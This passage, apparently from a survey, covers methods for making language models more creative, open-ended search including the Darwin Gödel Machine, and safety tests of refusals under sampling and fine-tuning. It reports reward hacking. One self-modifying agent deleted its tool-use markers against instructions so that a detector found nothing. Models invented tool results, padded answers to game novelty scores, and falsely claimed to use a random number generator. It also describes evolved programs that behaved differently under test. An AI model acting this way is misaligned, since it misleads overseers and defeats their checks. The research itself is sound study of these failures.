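All three trained versions produced more varied output but followed the prompt less closely. Human judges found CreativeInstruct's stories more creative than the ordinary assistants' in 70.3% of comparisons. The method did worse with Qwen3-32B, which has no public base model, so it was trained on texts from the older Qwen2.5 models. Its Vendi score rose from 2.52 to 3.29, but its writing score fell from 7.39 to 6.32.

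A more varied model can also be a better starting point for other training. Sahu and colleagues gave identical GRPO training in mathematics to an ordinary Qwen3-8B and to their more varied version. Theirs finished about 5 points higher on one set of problems and about 4 points higher on another. This is probably because varied attempts are more likely to include both successes and failures, and GRPO learns from the contrast.

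### The creative paradox and creative priming

Albalak and colleagues argue that training a model directly on its creative successes is partly self-defeating, because it makes those answers more likely to recur, and an answer that recurs is no longer new. They call this the creative paradox. Their solution, creative priming, is to train a separate model to write hints for the answering model, without changing the answering model itself. Training then reinforces ways of approaching a prompt rather than particular answers.

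For each prompt, the priming model writes eight hints of a few sentences, and the unchanged response model writes eight answers to each hint. A hint's reward is the product of six scores, so a low value for any of them spoils it. Three of the scores depend on the answers:

- their deviation from the response model's ordinary answers, multiplied by their quality
- their distance from one another
- their distance from the answers that other hints produced

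The other three concern the hint itself. A judge model rates whether the hint gives a way of thinking about this particular prompt. The hint must also differ from other hints for the same prompt and from hints for other prompts. The last requirement stops the priming model from giving the same advice, such as "be original", for every prompt. GRPO then updates the priming model.

One test prompt was to describe the first thing a time traveller notices in a new era. The ordinary model described a shimmering sky with floating platforms. The response model, given a hint to focus on one object that should not exist in that era, wrote about an obsidian tablet with strands of glowing metal in its cracks.

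The main comparison used Qwen3-8B for both roles, with 64 answers to each of 100 NoveltyBench prompts. All three trained methods in the table used a reward for deviation. The last column shows the number of clusters among the answers that passed the quality and novelty cut-offs.

| Method | Quality (out of 100) | Distinct answers | Novel, good and distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen3-8B | 90.5 | 18.1 | – |
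| Untrained priming model | 91.7 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| DGRPO | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Creative priming | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

Creative priming also led when none of the three methods had a reward for deviation. These results come from the people who proposed creative priming, chose the main measure and built one of the two competitors. They made some effort to be fair by giving DARLING five times as many passes through the training data and retraining DGRPO with larger groups, up to the 64 answers per prompt that creative priming uses.

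Albalak and colleagues' explanation for the advantage is less certain than the advantage itself. Each of the 64 primed answers responded to a different hint, while the directly trained models saw the same prompt 64 times, and varying a request increases variety without any training. The response model also couldn't get worse, because nobody was training it. Other results count against a strict version of the paradox. When they used the DGRPO and DARLING models to write hints for the ordinary Qwen3-8B, the filtered Vendi scores were 2.79 and 3.22, compared with 1.48 for hints from an untrained model and 4.70 for hints from the trained priming model. Direct training had evidently taught those two models something more general than a set of particular answers.

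The replay method for mathematics trains a model on its own past successes and makes its answers more varied, so such training doesn't always reduce variety. When it does, the cause may be that the model practises common successes more than rare ones. However, a puzzle with a fixed list of solutions is an easier case than a story, because the model only has to find solutions that somebody could have listed in advance.

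The practical case for creative priming is strongest in the transfer tests. The same priming model, trained only with Qwen3-8B, wrote hints for four commercial models:

| Response model | Distinct answers without hints | Distinct answers with hints | Quality without hints | Quality with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 90.2 | 94.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 18.4 | 91.7 | 95.1 |
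| GPT-5-nano | 6.0 | 26.8 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 32.3 | 89.7 | 94.3 |

An operator who cannot retrain a commercial model can therefore still steer it with hints from a trained one. The test did not include hints from an untrained model, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the training. Verbalized sampling alone gave Opus 4.8 more distinct answers (24.5) than hints alone, but fewer of them passed the cut-offs for quality and novelty (8.2 against 10.4). Using verbalized sampling to ask for eight answers to each hint gave 43.5 distinct answers, of which 32.5 passed. The hints require an extra model call, and they can't give the response model knowledge or skill that it lacks.

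### How models exploit novelty rewards

Rewards for novelty are easy to game, because changing a text's style also moves it away from its neighbours. Albalak and colleagues measured the style of the models they had trained with a reward for deviation. The last row shows how much the models' use of function words shifted, where 0 would mean no change.

| | Ordinary Qwen3-8B | DGRPO | DARLING | Creative priming |
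|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 261 | 23 | 410 | 141 |
| Answers with a list | 43% | 0.5% | 86% | 8% |
| Answers with bold text | 81% | 0.5% | 88% | 40% |
| Shift in function words | – | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.045 |

DGRPO's model learned to give terse answers. When asked to name a reputed job, it once replied "leadership, vision, execution" instead of naming one. DARLING's model wrote long answers full of headings and bullet points. Creative priming changed style least, though it also roughly halved the length of the answers. In one of its failures, the response model was given a hint to name the coolest unsolved problem without explaining it, and repeated the question instead.

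Examples from Li and colleagues suggest how DARLING, which rewards both quality and variety, can also reward long explanations. Asked four times to pick a number, Llama-3.3-70B answered 53 every time. After training, it gave 53 twice, 73 once and 67 once, with several sentences about its method. Three of the four answers falsely attributed the number to a cryptographically strong random number generator, which the model could not have used because it was only writing text. A classifier may treat two 53s with different explanations as different answers, and a reward model may score the confident detail highly.

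Counting new phrases is even easier to exploit. When Li and colleagues replaced DARLING's classifier with the share of an answer's four-word phrases that were absent from the other answers to the same problem, a model solving mathematics problems began adding text after its final answer. After solving one geometry problem, it discussed which parts had been hard and predicted how it would rate the question. Other answers switched to a different language. The checker assessed only the solution, so the padding raised the diversity score without affecting the reward for correctness. Giving the bonus only to correct answers, as ExTra does, would not necessarily prevent this, because padded answers can be correct.

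More training data per step didn't cure DGRPO either. Albalak and colleagues increased its group size from 8 to 64:

| Answers per group | Quality | Deviation (× 100) | Distinct answers | Novel, good and distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.3 | 25.6 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| 16 | 74.7 | 26.9 | 33.9 | 7.9 |
| 32 | 81.5 | 28.0 | 35.8 | 15.3 |
| 64 | 69.1 | 33.5 | 24.5 | 9.7 |

Deviation rose at every step. Quality fluctuated before falling to its lowest value, and some of that movement could be chance, because the reported error margins reflect differences between prompts, not between training runs. An operator who watched only deviation would have chosen the largest group, which had the worst quality and the fewest distinct answers. A reward for distance from siblings shrinks as the siblings become more alike, but a model can keep earning a reward for distance from a fixed reference set while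 its answers converge on a new common answer.

Albalak and colleagues take the decline at 64 as support for the creative paradox, but DGRPO's quality formula offers a simpler explanation. An answer that the reward model scores 0 already has a quality of 0.993, and quality cannot exceed 1. Beyond that point, better writing adds almost nothing to the reward, while extra distance still increases it. This would also explain why squaring quality didn't help, since 0.993² is still 0.987. DARLING multiplies by the raw score, which keeps rising for better answers, and its quality held up better. If this explanation is right, a different quality formula might recover much of DGRPO's lost performance.

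The length of training also affects how varied a model's answers are. Without a reward for deviation, DARLING's model gave 26.5 distinct answers after four passes through the data and 20.5 after ten. With the reward, the number peaked at 29.9 after six passes. An operator could save intermediate versions, test each one and keep the best.

### What the developers tested for safety

Neither Albalak and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report testing whether their trained models refuse harmful requests less often. ExTra's main evaluation covers accuracy and exploration in mathematics, and CreativeInstruct's covers the diversity and quality of stories. Both safe and unsafe models could score highly on these tests.

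Ismayilzada and colleagues warn that their models were more likely to write unsafe or toxic answers, even to prompts that did not ask for them, but they give no figures for how often this happened. They advise against using the models where safety is critical, and they favour releasing the models and data only to people who sign a licence.

The researchers' observation also doesn't show that the novelty weights caused the unsafe answers. The data they collected include responses to tests of malevolent creativity, which ask people to think of original ways to cause harm. If such responses were among the training pairs, a model could have learned harmful content from them under any weighting. The researchers also had a model given ordinary preference training on the same pairs, without the novelty weights. Counting unsafe answers from both models would have helped separate the effect of the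 weights from the effect of the data.

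## Running an open-ended search

The operator of an open-ended search has to decide which candidates to keep. These may be robot controllers, computer programs or whole agents. On some problems, keeping the candidates that come closest to the goal almost always fails, even though it seems the obvious rule.

### Why ignoring the goal can help

A problem is deceptive when apparent progress leads to a dead end. Someone caught in a Chinese finger trap, for example, has to push their fingers together before they can pull them out. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) built a deceptive maze for a simulated robot. Some of its dead ends run towards the goal, so the robot has to move away from the goal before reaching it.

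A small neural network steered each robot. An evolutionary algorithm scored the robots, copied the networks of the highest scorers with random changes, called mutations, and repeated the process. When the score was closeness to the goal, 3 of 40 runs solved the maze. When the score was how far a robot finished from where other robots had finished, 39 of 40 runs solved it, after trying about 35,000 robots on average. When robots were chosen at random, 4 of 40 runs solved it, so scoring by closeness to the goal did not help.

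Novelty search, as Lehman and Stanley named the method, works like this:

1. Run each candidate and record its behaviour, which in the maze is the point where the robot finishes.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours among the current candidates and an archive of earlier ones.
3. Compute the candidate's novelty, which is its average distance from those k neighbours.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.
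5. Copy and mutate the most novel candidates, and repeat until one reaches the goal.

If μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest neighbours of candidate x, then

novelty of x = [d(x, μ₁) + … + d(x, μₖ)] / k.

In the maze, d is the squared distance between finishing points. If k is 2, a robot that finishes 1 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4) / 2, or 2.5, and one that finishes 10 and 20 units away scores 250. The archive used for comparison grows during the search, so finishing in a dead end no longer scores highly once several robots have done it. Robots that get out of the dead end then score higher, even if they end up further from the goal.

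The result depends on what counts as behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley recorded only a robot's distance from the goal, robots in different parts of the maze could count as behaving alike, and 11 of 40 runs succeeded. They also removed two outer walls, so that robots could keep reaching new places in the empty space outside without learning to navigate. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and the goal-driven search in 2. Free text resembles this open maze because a system can always produce new strings of nonsense.

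Novelty search also did better in later tests with other mazes. In the most deceptive maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), goal-driven search failed in all 100 runs and novelty search succeeded in 48.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity search keeps the best example of each of many different kinds of solution. Its best-known form is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The operator chooses a measure of performance and a few features that should vary, then divides the features into a grid. For robots, performance could be speed and the features could be height and weight. The search then runs as follows:

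1. Generate some random designs, test them, and put each in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in one cell, keep the fastest.
2. Pick a filled cell at random, and copy and mutate its design.
3. Test the new design and find its cell.
4. Store it if the cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant. Otherwise discard it.
5. Return to step 2 until time or money runs out.

An invented grid might look like this after a few rounds, with speeds in metres per second:

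| | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3.0 | 2.2 | empty |
| Tall | 1.4 | empty | 0.9 |

Suppose a mutation gives the short, light robot longer legs, producing a tall, light robot that moves at 1.9. A search that kept only the fastest design would throw it away. MAP-Elites compares it with the existing tall, light robot, which moves at 1.4, and keeps the new one. If another mutation produces a tall, medium-weight robot that moves at 0.5, that design fills an empty cell, and its descendants may be fast. Mouret and Clune report that the method often finds a better top design than searches that look only for the best, though they describe their experiments as preliminary.

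The grid also limits endless nonsense, since a candidate can't enter an occupied cell just by being strange. But a bad design can still fill an empty cell, so an operator who wants every result to be usable also needs a minimum standard. Some cells may stay empty because no robot with those features can exist. The main drawback is the amount of testing, since the method needs a large number of evaluations, as Mouret (2018) acknowledges in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. With five levels per feature, a grid has 25 cells for two features and 15,625 for six.

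### Rewarding curiosity

Reinforcement learning has its own version of novelty search. An agent that earns a reward only when it finishes a long task may never stumble on the right sequence of actions, so designers add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, called states. The simplest bonus depends on N(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s:

bonus = β / √N(s), where β sets the strength of the bonus.

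With β at 1, the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that this rule is close to optimal when states are few enough to list. An agent with a camera rarely sees exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count would be 1. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces the count with a pseudo-count, an estimate of how often the agent has seen something similar. The estimate comes from a model of how probable each image is.

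Another approach is to reward prediction error. The agent learns to predict what will happen next and earns a bonus when it is wrong, on the theory that it predicts badly where it has little experience. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), agents learned to play many Atari games with no other reward.

### The noisy TV

A curious agent can get stuck watching a television whose channels change at random, because it can never predict the next picture and so keeps earning the curiosity bonus. This was only a thought experiment until the researchers who ran the Atari experiments put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel.

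Suppose an agent predicts whether a light will be on behind a door, and its reward is the square of its prediction error. It starts with a probability of 0.5, so its first reward is 0.25. If the light is always on, the agent learns this and the reward falls to 0. If a coin toss decides whether the light is on, 0.5 remains the best possible prediction, and the agent receives 0.25 every time it opens the door. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes this as confusing epistemic uncertainty, which more experience can reduce, with aleatoric uncertainty, which it can't.

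The oldest remedy is to reward learning progress, the fall in prediction error, instead of the error itself. The agent then gets a reward for watching the predictable light while it is learning about it, and on average gets none for watching the coin toss. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* still recommends a version of this. But error is an imperfect sign of learning. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out that a model may keep changing internally while its error stays flat or even rises, and that researchers have not settled what should count as progress.

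*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes another attempt, in which the agent predicts only the features of the world that its actions can affect. This works for a television that changes channels by itself, but fails when the agent holds the remote control, because the random pictures then depend on what the agent does.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) computes a novelty bonus without predicting future states. A network with random, fixed parameters turns each state into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The bonus is the second network's squared error, which is high for states unlike the ones it has trained on. The same picture always gives the same numbers, so the bonus for watching a television with a limited set of channels eventually fades. A television that showed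 new pictures forever could still keep the bonus high.

### Language models as judges of what is interesting

An agent that seeks learning progress can still spend its time on trivial tasks. For example, it can keep learning to arrange cutlery in slightly different ways and make measurable progress each time. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue that every formula for interestingness has loopholes like this, and that language models have absorbed a sense of what people find interesting from human writing.

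They tested the idea in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. The agent could practise 15 useful tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe, 90 dull variations, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that it could never complete. Training worked like this:

1. The software measures how much the agent's success rate on each task has changed recently, and gives tasks with larger changes more weight.
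2. GPT-3 reads a list of what the agent already does well and predicts which of the other tasks are interesting.
3. The software multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001.
4. It draws the next training task at random according to these weights.

If collecting wood has a weight of 0.6 and making a pickaxe has a weight of 0.3, the agent would normally practise collecting wood twice as often as making a pickaxe. After the model's judgement is applied, the agent practises making a pickaxe 500 times as often as collecting wood.

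| How the software chose tasks | All tasks learned | Useful tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| Learning progress and GPT-3 | 82 | 14 |

An agent was counted as having learned a task if it succeeded at least 20% of the time. Each run took about 33 hours on one graphics processor. The agent trained with GPT-3's help learned more tasks overall, including boring ones, even though it spent less time practising them. However, the test was fairly easy for the judge because the researchers had made the boring tasks by repeating the interesting ones.

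*OMNI* also includes an experiment without a fixed task list, in which GPT-4 invents kitchen tasks and writes the code that checks whether a robot has completed them. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a model writes the training environments too. The system retrieves the archived tasks most similar to each new one and asks a model whether the new task is interesting by comparison. This is novelty search with a model's judgement in place of a distance measure. The judge can reject a trivial variation that an embedding model would score as new, provided it is stricter than the judges Bao and colleagues tested.

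### From mutation to self-modification

Language models also changed how searches produce new candidates. A random edit to a program usually breaks it, but a model trained on code can propose sensible edits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this use of models to a system called Evolution through Large Models.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, applied open-ended search to mathematics. A language model reads a few of the best programs so far and writes a new one, an automatic evaluator runs and scores it, and a database stores the new program if it works. The database keeps several separate populations so that one family of programs does not take over. FunSearch found 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, beating the previous record of 496. Its successor AlphaEvolve, from 2025, can edit whole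 programs instead of a single function. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method used since 1969. FunSearch needed millions of samples from its model, while AlphaEvolve, with stronger models, needed thousands.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, turned the search on the agent itself. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version relies on tests. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software around it, and repeats these steps:

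1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Have another model read the record of a task that the parent failed, and propose one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that change to its own code, which creates a child.
4. Test the child on 10 programming tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code.
5. Add every child that can still edit code to the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

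The language model's parameters never change. The improvements are to tools and working methods, such as replacing a few lines of a file instead of rewriting all of it, or trying again when a first attempt changed only the tests.

The parent's chance of selection is proportional to

1 / (1 + exp(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where a is its share of tasks solved and n is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four such children gets 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. One that solves 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the search is more likely to build on the weaker but less explored agent.

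After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in Python projects, up from 20% at the start. On a sample of Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%, and on the full set from 14.2% to 30.7%. These were respectable scores in early 2025, about equal to the best open, human-designed agent on the same SWE-bench tasks, and are now mainly of historical interest. The comparison between versions of the search is more useful:

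| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, modifies the newest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Two ancestors of the winning SWE-bench agent had scored worse than their own parents, much as a robot in the deceptive maze has to move away from the goal to reach it. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded them. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead is probably more than luck, but the researchers give no such figures for the other versions.

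The SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 each for the version without an archive and the one in which the original agent makes every change. Much of the money went to testing. A 60-task evaluation cost about $350, so evaluating the 41 of 80 children that could still edit code would come to roughly $14,000.

The gains transferred unevenly to other language models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used in the search, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%. But on Polyglot, the agent that had evolved with o3-mini gained only 1.2 or 1.3 points when the researchers switched it to a Claude model. An operator who plans to change models should therefore compare the original and evolved agents again on the new model before relying on the evolved one.

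### Successors in 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit the procedure that decides how to improve it. It also depends on agents getting better at modifying themselves as they get better at their task, which is plausible for programming but not for poetry. *Hyperagents* (2026) keeps the archive and makes the improvement procedure part of the code that agents can change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* attributes gains in more than one field to this approach.

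According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the search picks parents by scoring each agent's clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. A mediocre agent can then rank above a strong one if its descendants do better. The survey also describes Live-SWE-agent, which modifies its own tools while it works on a task, so it needs no separate period of evolution.

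Researchers now study the cost of these searches. *FrugalEvo* (2026) addresses it for evolving programs, and *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) targets the expensive testing step. Cheaper searches would let operators run more rounds, but operators rely on tests to learn whether a change helped, and even tests can mislead.

### Satisfying the score in unintended ways

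Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the designers wanted. People who work with evolutionary algorithms have swapped stories about it for decades. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers for such stories and published 32 of the most striking in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Because of this selection, the collection can't be used to estimate how often reward hacking happens, but they believe a gap between the intended goal and the actual score is the most common source of surprise in their field.

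In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. They became tall and rigid and gained a brief burst of speed by falling over instead of walking. Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolving it, produced similar tricks. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and a test that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched some target files. One program deleted the files, and the faulty test then gave every program a perfect score.

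Charles Ofria's experiment shows how a search can defeat a safety check. Ofria was studying small programs that copy themselves and wanted to remove any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent, so the system first tested each mutant in a separate environment. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then rose, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. After Ofria made the test inputs match the normal environment, some programs did the tasks that sped up their copying only part of the time, which gave them a chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line. Programs that happened to behave differently under test had survived and left descendants, though they were far too simple to intend to deceive anyone.

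Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that the gap between the score and the desired result may be harder to control in an open-ended search. In ordinary training, the score is meant to describe the desired result. In an open-ended search, it is often only a guess about which pressure will eventually produce something useful, as selection for survival and reproduction happened to produce human intelligence.

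The Darwin Gödel Machine's main experiment left an obvious opportunity to cheat, because the model that proposed improvements had access to the benchmark's private tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign that agents had stored the answers. But they found reward hacking in a separate run of 150 rounds, which was meant to stop agents from inventing tool results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes did this when its input was very long, writing out a command and a list of passed tests without running anything.

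To detect this, the researchers had the software add special markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with real improvements, such as deleting invented results from its output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its line of descent, but it had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector had nothing to find. An operator who took the highest-scoring agent would have chosen that one. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when they left the code visible.

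## Testing whether more varied text is less safe

The agent that removed its own markers could cheat because it could edit code. A model that only writes text can't do that, but its text can still help someone commit a crime or mislead a reader. Efforts to make a model more creative could make such harmful text more common in three ways. Each answer could become more likely to be harmful, for instance if a higher temperature makes the model refuse less often. Sampling more answers gives rare failures more chances to occur. Training the model for novelty could also weaken the refusals it learned in post-training.

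Researchers usually test for harmful content by sending a model harmful requests and recording its refusal rate, the share it declines. Factual accuracy needs separate tests, because a model can refuse every harmful request and still invent facts.

### How rare failures add up

If each answer independently has a chance p of being harmful, the chance that at least one of n answers is harmful is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

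If p is 0.1%, the chance of at least one harmful answer among 64 is 6.2%, about 62 times the chance for a single answer. If a new prompt doubles p to 0.2%, the chance among 64 roughly doubles, to 12%. A test that draws one answer per request would miss the larger increase, which comes from drawing 64 answers.

How much this matters depends on how many of the answers each person sees. If a program shows each reader one of the 64 at random, that reader's risk is still p. But a user who receives all 64 and is looking for harmful help needs only one of them to contain it.

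The formula also assumes that every prompt carries the same risk. Suppose instead that one prompt in 1,000 always produces a harmful answer and the others never do. The average chance per answer is still 0.1%, but drawing 64 answers to every prompt doesn't increase the number of prompts that produce harm. Real models fall between these two extremes. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, and had a judge model classify every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one kind of answer.

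Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers fell into the same category. Of the requests involving copyright, 89.3% were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. Repeated sampling is therefore most informative for borderline requests, where a model's decision may depend on chance.

### Temperature and refusals

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven open models on 2,650 prompts. For each prompt that a model refused at temperature 0, they drew ten answers at higher temperatures, using cut-offs to keep the text coherent. At temperature 2, an average of 91.9% of the answers were still refusals. But for 14.5% to 38.2% of these prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten answers was coherent and did not refuse. The average share across the seven models rose from 11% at temperature 1 to 23% at temperature 2.

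If every prompt had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal each time, about 57% of prompts would have lost it at least once in ten answers. Part of the gap between 57% and 23% exists because the 8.1% includes incoherent answers and the ten-answer figures don't. The rest of the gap suggests that some prompts lose their refusal repeatedly while others almost never do.

At temperature 0, models word their refusals so uniformly that software can usually recognise a refusal from its first few tokens. On one set of harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-7B began 87 of its 91 refusals with "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43% of its answers to prompts it had refused departed from the usual opening within four tokens. About half of those answers matched no known refusal opening, and the rest refused in different words.

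These figures should not be read as rates of harm. Howard and colleagues' main measure starts from prompts that a model refused at temperature 0, so it can record lost refusals but not new ones. About half of all the prompts were ones that a model should answer, and losing a mistaken refusal is an improvement. For Llama-3.1-8B, they also report the share of prompts that the model handled correctly, either by refusing what it should refuse or by answering what it should answer. This share fell by 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points between temperatures 1 and 2 on the three benchmarks, with incoherent answers counted as failures. When a model had answered a prompt harmlessly at temperature 0, only 0.7% to 1.4% of its answers at temperature 2 were harmful.

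At more ordinary temperatures, the evidence is mixed. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B gave inconsistent decisions on 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. Yet full compliance across the four models was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some answers may have been too incoherent to be useful, although a temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Models based on Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled more unsafe requests on average at 0.7, but the results of individual training runs overlapped. For models based on Mistral-7B, temperature made no discernible difference.

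d'Aloisio and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, searched for settings that would make Qwen3.5 0.8B less harmful, and their results suggest that encouraging repetition helps. They had picked this tiny model because it gave the most harmful answers of those they tested, so the finding may not extend to better-protected ones. Less variety isn't always safer, either: Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026), in *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, found that systems that choose from several candidate answers can also become less safe when those candidates are less varied.

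An operator who wants a high temperature can keep most of the model's refusals. In Howard and colleagues' method, the software begins an answer at temperature 0. If the answer opens like a refusal and continues as one, the user receives it. Otherwise, the software discards it and samples a new answer at the high temperature. The method raised the share of refusals that survived at temperature 2 from 91.9% to 98.3% and lengthened the typical response time by only 2% to 4%. It can't help with harmful requests that the model already answers at temperature 0.

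### The safety test of verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling, which asks for several answers with a probability attached to each, might also make a model refuse harmful requests less often. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 353 harmful prompts from the StrongReject benchmark, using the benchmark's own judge. They ran the prompts on six models: Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, and the open models Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-70B. The table gives the average refusal rates.

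| Method | Refusal rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 98.22% | – |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 98.58% | +0.36 |
| Follow-up requests | 98.60% | +0.38 |
| Plain list | 97.20% | −1.02 |
| Verbalized sampling | 97.45% | −0.77 |
| Verbalized sampling with step-by-step reasoning | 97.81% | −0.41 |
| Verbalized sampling over several turns | 97.91% | −0.31 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that verbalized sampling does not compromise safety. They also found that the models varied the wording of their refusals without changing the decision to refuse. When asked for the quickest way to start a forest fire, one model's refusals included a flat refusal, a warning that arson is illegal and dangerous, and an appeal to respect nature. These would count as different answers in a diversity score, although none of them gives the requested information.

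The same figures are less reassuring as failure rates, because the share of harmful prompts that the models did not refuse rose from 1.78% with direct requests to 2.55% with verbalized sampling, an increase of 43%. With 353 prompts, that is an increase from about six failures per model to nine. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. If it is real, a service that receives a million harmful requests would fail to refuse 7,700 more of them with verbalized sampling.

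### How many prompts a safety test needs

A standard approximation gives the number of independent prompts needed for each method:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 prompts per method. With 353 prompts, the chance of detecting that rise is about one in five.

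For a single model, 353 prompts are enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1.78% to roughly 6%. Zhang and colleagues' test is therefore good evidence against a collapse in refusals but weak evidence against a moderate increase in failures. Detecting the difference they observed, from 1.78% to 2.55%, would take about 5,600 prompts per method.

Combining the six models gives 2,118 answers per method, but these are not independent, because every model received the same prompts. A request that is hard to recognise as harmful may draw unsafe answers from several models at once. Ten rewordings of one request are not independent either. An operator can save some effort by running both methods on the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt, which removes much of the variation due to differences in difficulty between prompts.

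Drawing several answers to each prompt also makes the results more reliable. At temperature 1, Larsen found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the verdict from repeated sampling only 90.3% of the time. Between 5% and 12% of requests, depending on the model, got more than one verdict even at temperature 0. Larsen attributes this to tiny rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistent judging. An operator should therefore run the old method twice before comparing it with a new one, to measure how much the results vary between identical runs.

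### Fine-tuning and refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken refusals. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned their two models on versions of Dolly and Alpaca, public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, that contained no safety-related questions. They repeated each training run five times with different random seeds, then tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning substantially increased the share of requests the models fulfilled in every case, but the size of the increase varied by chance between runs. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests in one run and 82% in another.

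To find out whether the new content or the training process was responsible, the researchers had the original Llama model answer the same questions, then trained it on those answers. This weakened refusals much less. With the Dolly questions, the model became a little safer after the first pass, though it ended slightly less safe than it began. The main cause therefore seems to be the difference between the training text and what the model would have written itself.

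Novelty training might do more damage than ordinary fine-tuning, because it pushes a model away from what it would have written. But it might do less when it uses reinforcement learning, because the model then learns from its own answers and a penalty usually limits how far it drifts. CreativeInstruct is more like the experiment with new content, because it fine-tunes an assistant on text that a base model partly wrote. Creative priming doesn't change the answering model, so it can't erode that model's training, although a hint could still make a particular answer more harmful.

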